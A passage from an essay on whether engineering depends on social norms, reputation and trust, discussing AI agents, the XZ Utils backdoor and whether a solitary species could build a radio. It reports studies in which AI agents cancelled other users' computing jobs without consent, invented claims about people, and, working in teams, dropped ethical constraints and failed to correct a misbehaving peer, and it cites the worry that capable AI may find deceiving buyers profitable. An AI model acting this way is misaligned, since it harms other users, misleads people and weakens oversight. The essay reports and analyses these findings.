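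Reputation also requires that a cheat can't just change its name. Hanson points out that people can build and lose reputations because others can compare notes about the same identifiable person. A machine that can copy itself and open a new account has less to lose from a bad reputation, so its customers would want to know who owned it. Grace thinks AI systems are at a disadvantage even when they behave well, because people who can't tell what a system values have a reason to give the job to someone else.

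The case of "Jia Tan", the attacker behind the XZ Utils back door, shows that someone can get far in a community without sharing its norms. The deception depended on good engineering and a detailed understanding of what volunteers expect from one another, but the attacker didn't need to care about those norms.

The AI teams had some milder cases. In the computing-budget setting, agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without the consent of those users' agents between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it. In the shared orders and bookings, more than half of the Claude teams' runs included at least one made-up claim about a person. Paliskara and colleagues used AI models to judge both kinds of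 behaviour without checking them against human judgements, so the exact figures are uncertain.

A defender of norms can answer that deceivers depend on other people's honesty. Jia Tan succeeded because people had stopped checking, as most volunteers are honest. If every engineer calculated as the bolt-selling machine does, every buyer would have to test enough to keep fraud unprofitable.

I find this argument convincing about engineering as a whole, and it means that norms save an enormous amount of inspection. But it doesn't show that every participant has to hold those norms. For many products it doesn't even show that anyone has to, since a suspicious buyer can test the product, as with a pump. The argument is strongest for things like airliners, which no buyer could test for long enough.

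### Could a solitary species build a radio?

A more ambitious argument is that any species with advanced technology must be social. Building a radio takes more know-how and labour than one individual can supply in a lifetime, so the species has to accumulate techniques across many individuals. Most of them will be strangers to one another, and strangers work together only if they have some form of trust.

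The octopus is uncertain evidence that engineering depends on social life. It can solve puzzles and open jars, but it lives mostly alone, usually dies within a few years, and never learns anything from its parents. Its solitude may not be what holds it back, though, because it also lives under water, where it can't light a fire or smelt copper. Social life alone is not enough for engineering, since termites cooperate in vast numbers and have never made a tool that improved from one generation to the next.

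The argument is weakest at its first step, because what one individual can do in a lifetime depends on the individual. A creature that lived for 50,000 years, remembered everything and had as many arms as it wanted might build a radio by itself. Evolution may never produce one, since a long-lived genius with no inherited techniques has to survive for a very long time before its intelligence gives it a net advantage. Machines don't have to evolve, so the argument could be entirely correct about species and a solitary machine could still do engineering, provided that a social species built it.

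We also know of only one species that has built a radio. Humans are social, but we also live on land and have hands, and we can't tell from one example which of these traits are needed to build a radio.

### Cooperation without kindness

Even if engineering requires social abilities, a machine that had them need not be conscious. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey has argued that consciousness evolved because it helps people understand one another by letting them consult their own feelings. If he is right, social skill is some evidence of consciousness in an animal that evolved as we did. But a machine might predict a supplier's behaviour from past invoices, without any feelings to consult.

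The machine would not need good will either. Grace observes that particularly evil people mostly behave acceptably because it is in their interests, but she suspects that this would less often be in the interests of more capable creatures, such as advanced AI systems. In the bolt model, a seller that is better at hiding fraud lowers $q$, so fraud may become more profitable than honesty.

Cooperation inside a group can also make the group worse for everyone outside it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software. The teams met business goals better but departed further from the ethical rules their models had been trained to follow. Agents in the teams focused on their own small part of the problem and dropped ethical constraints that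 applied to the whole. When one agent misbehaved, the others failed to correct it.
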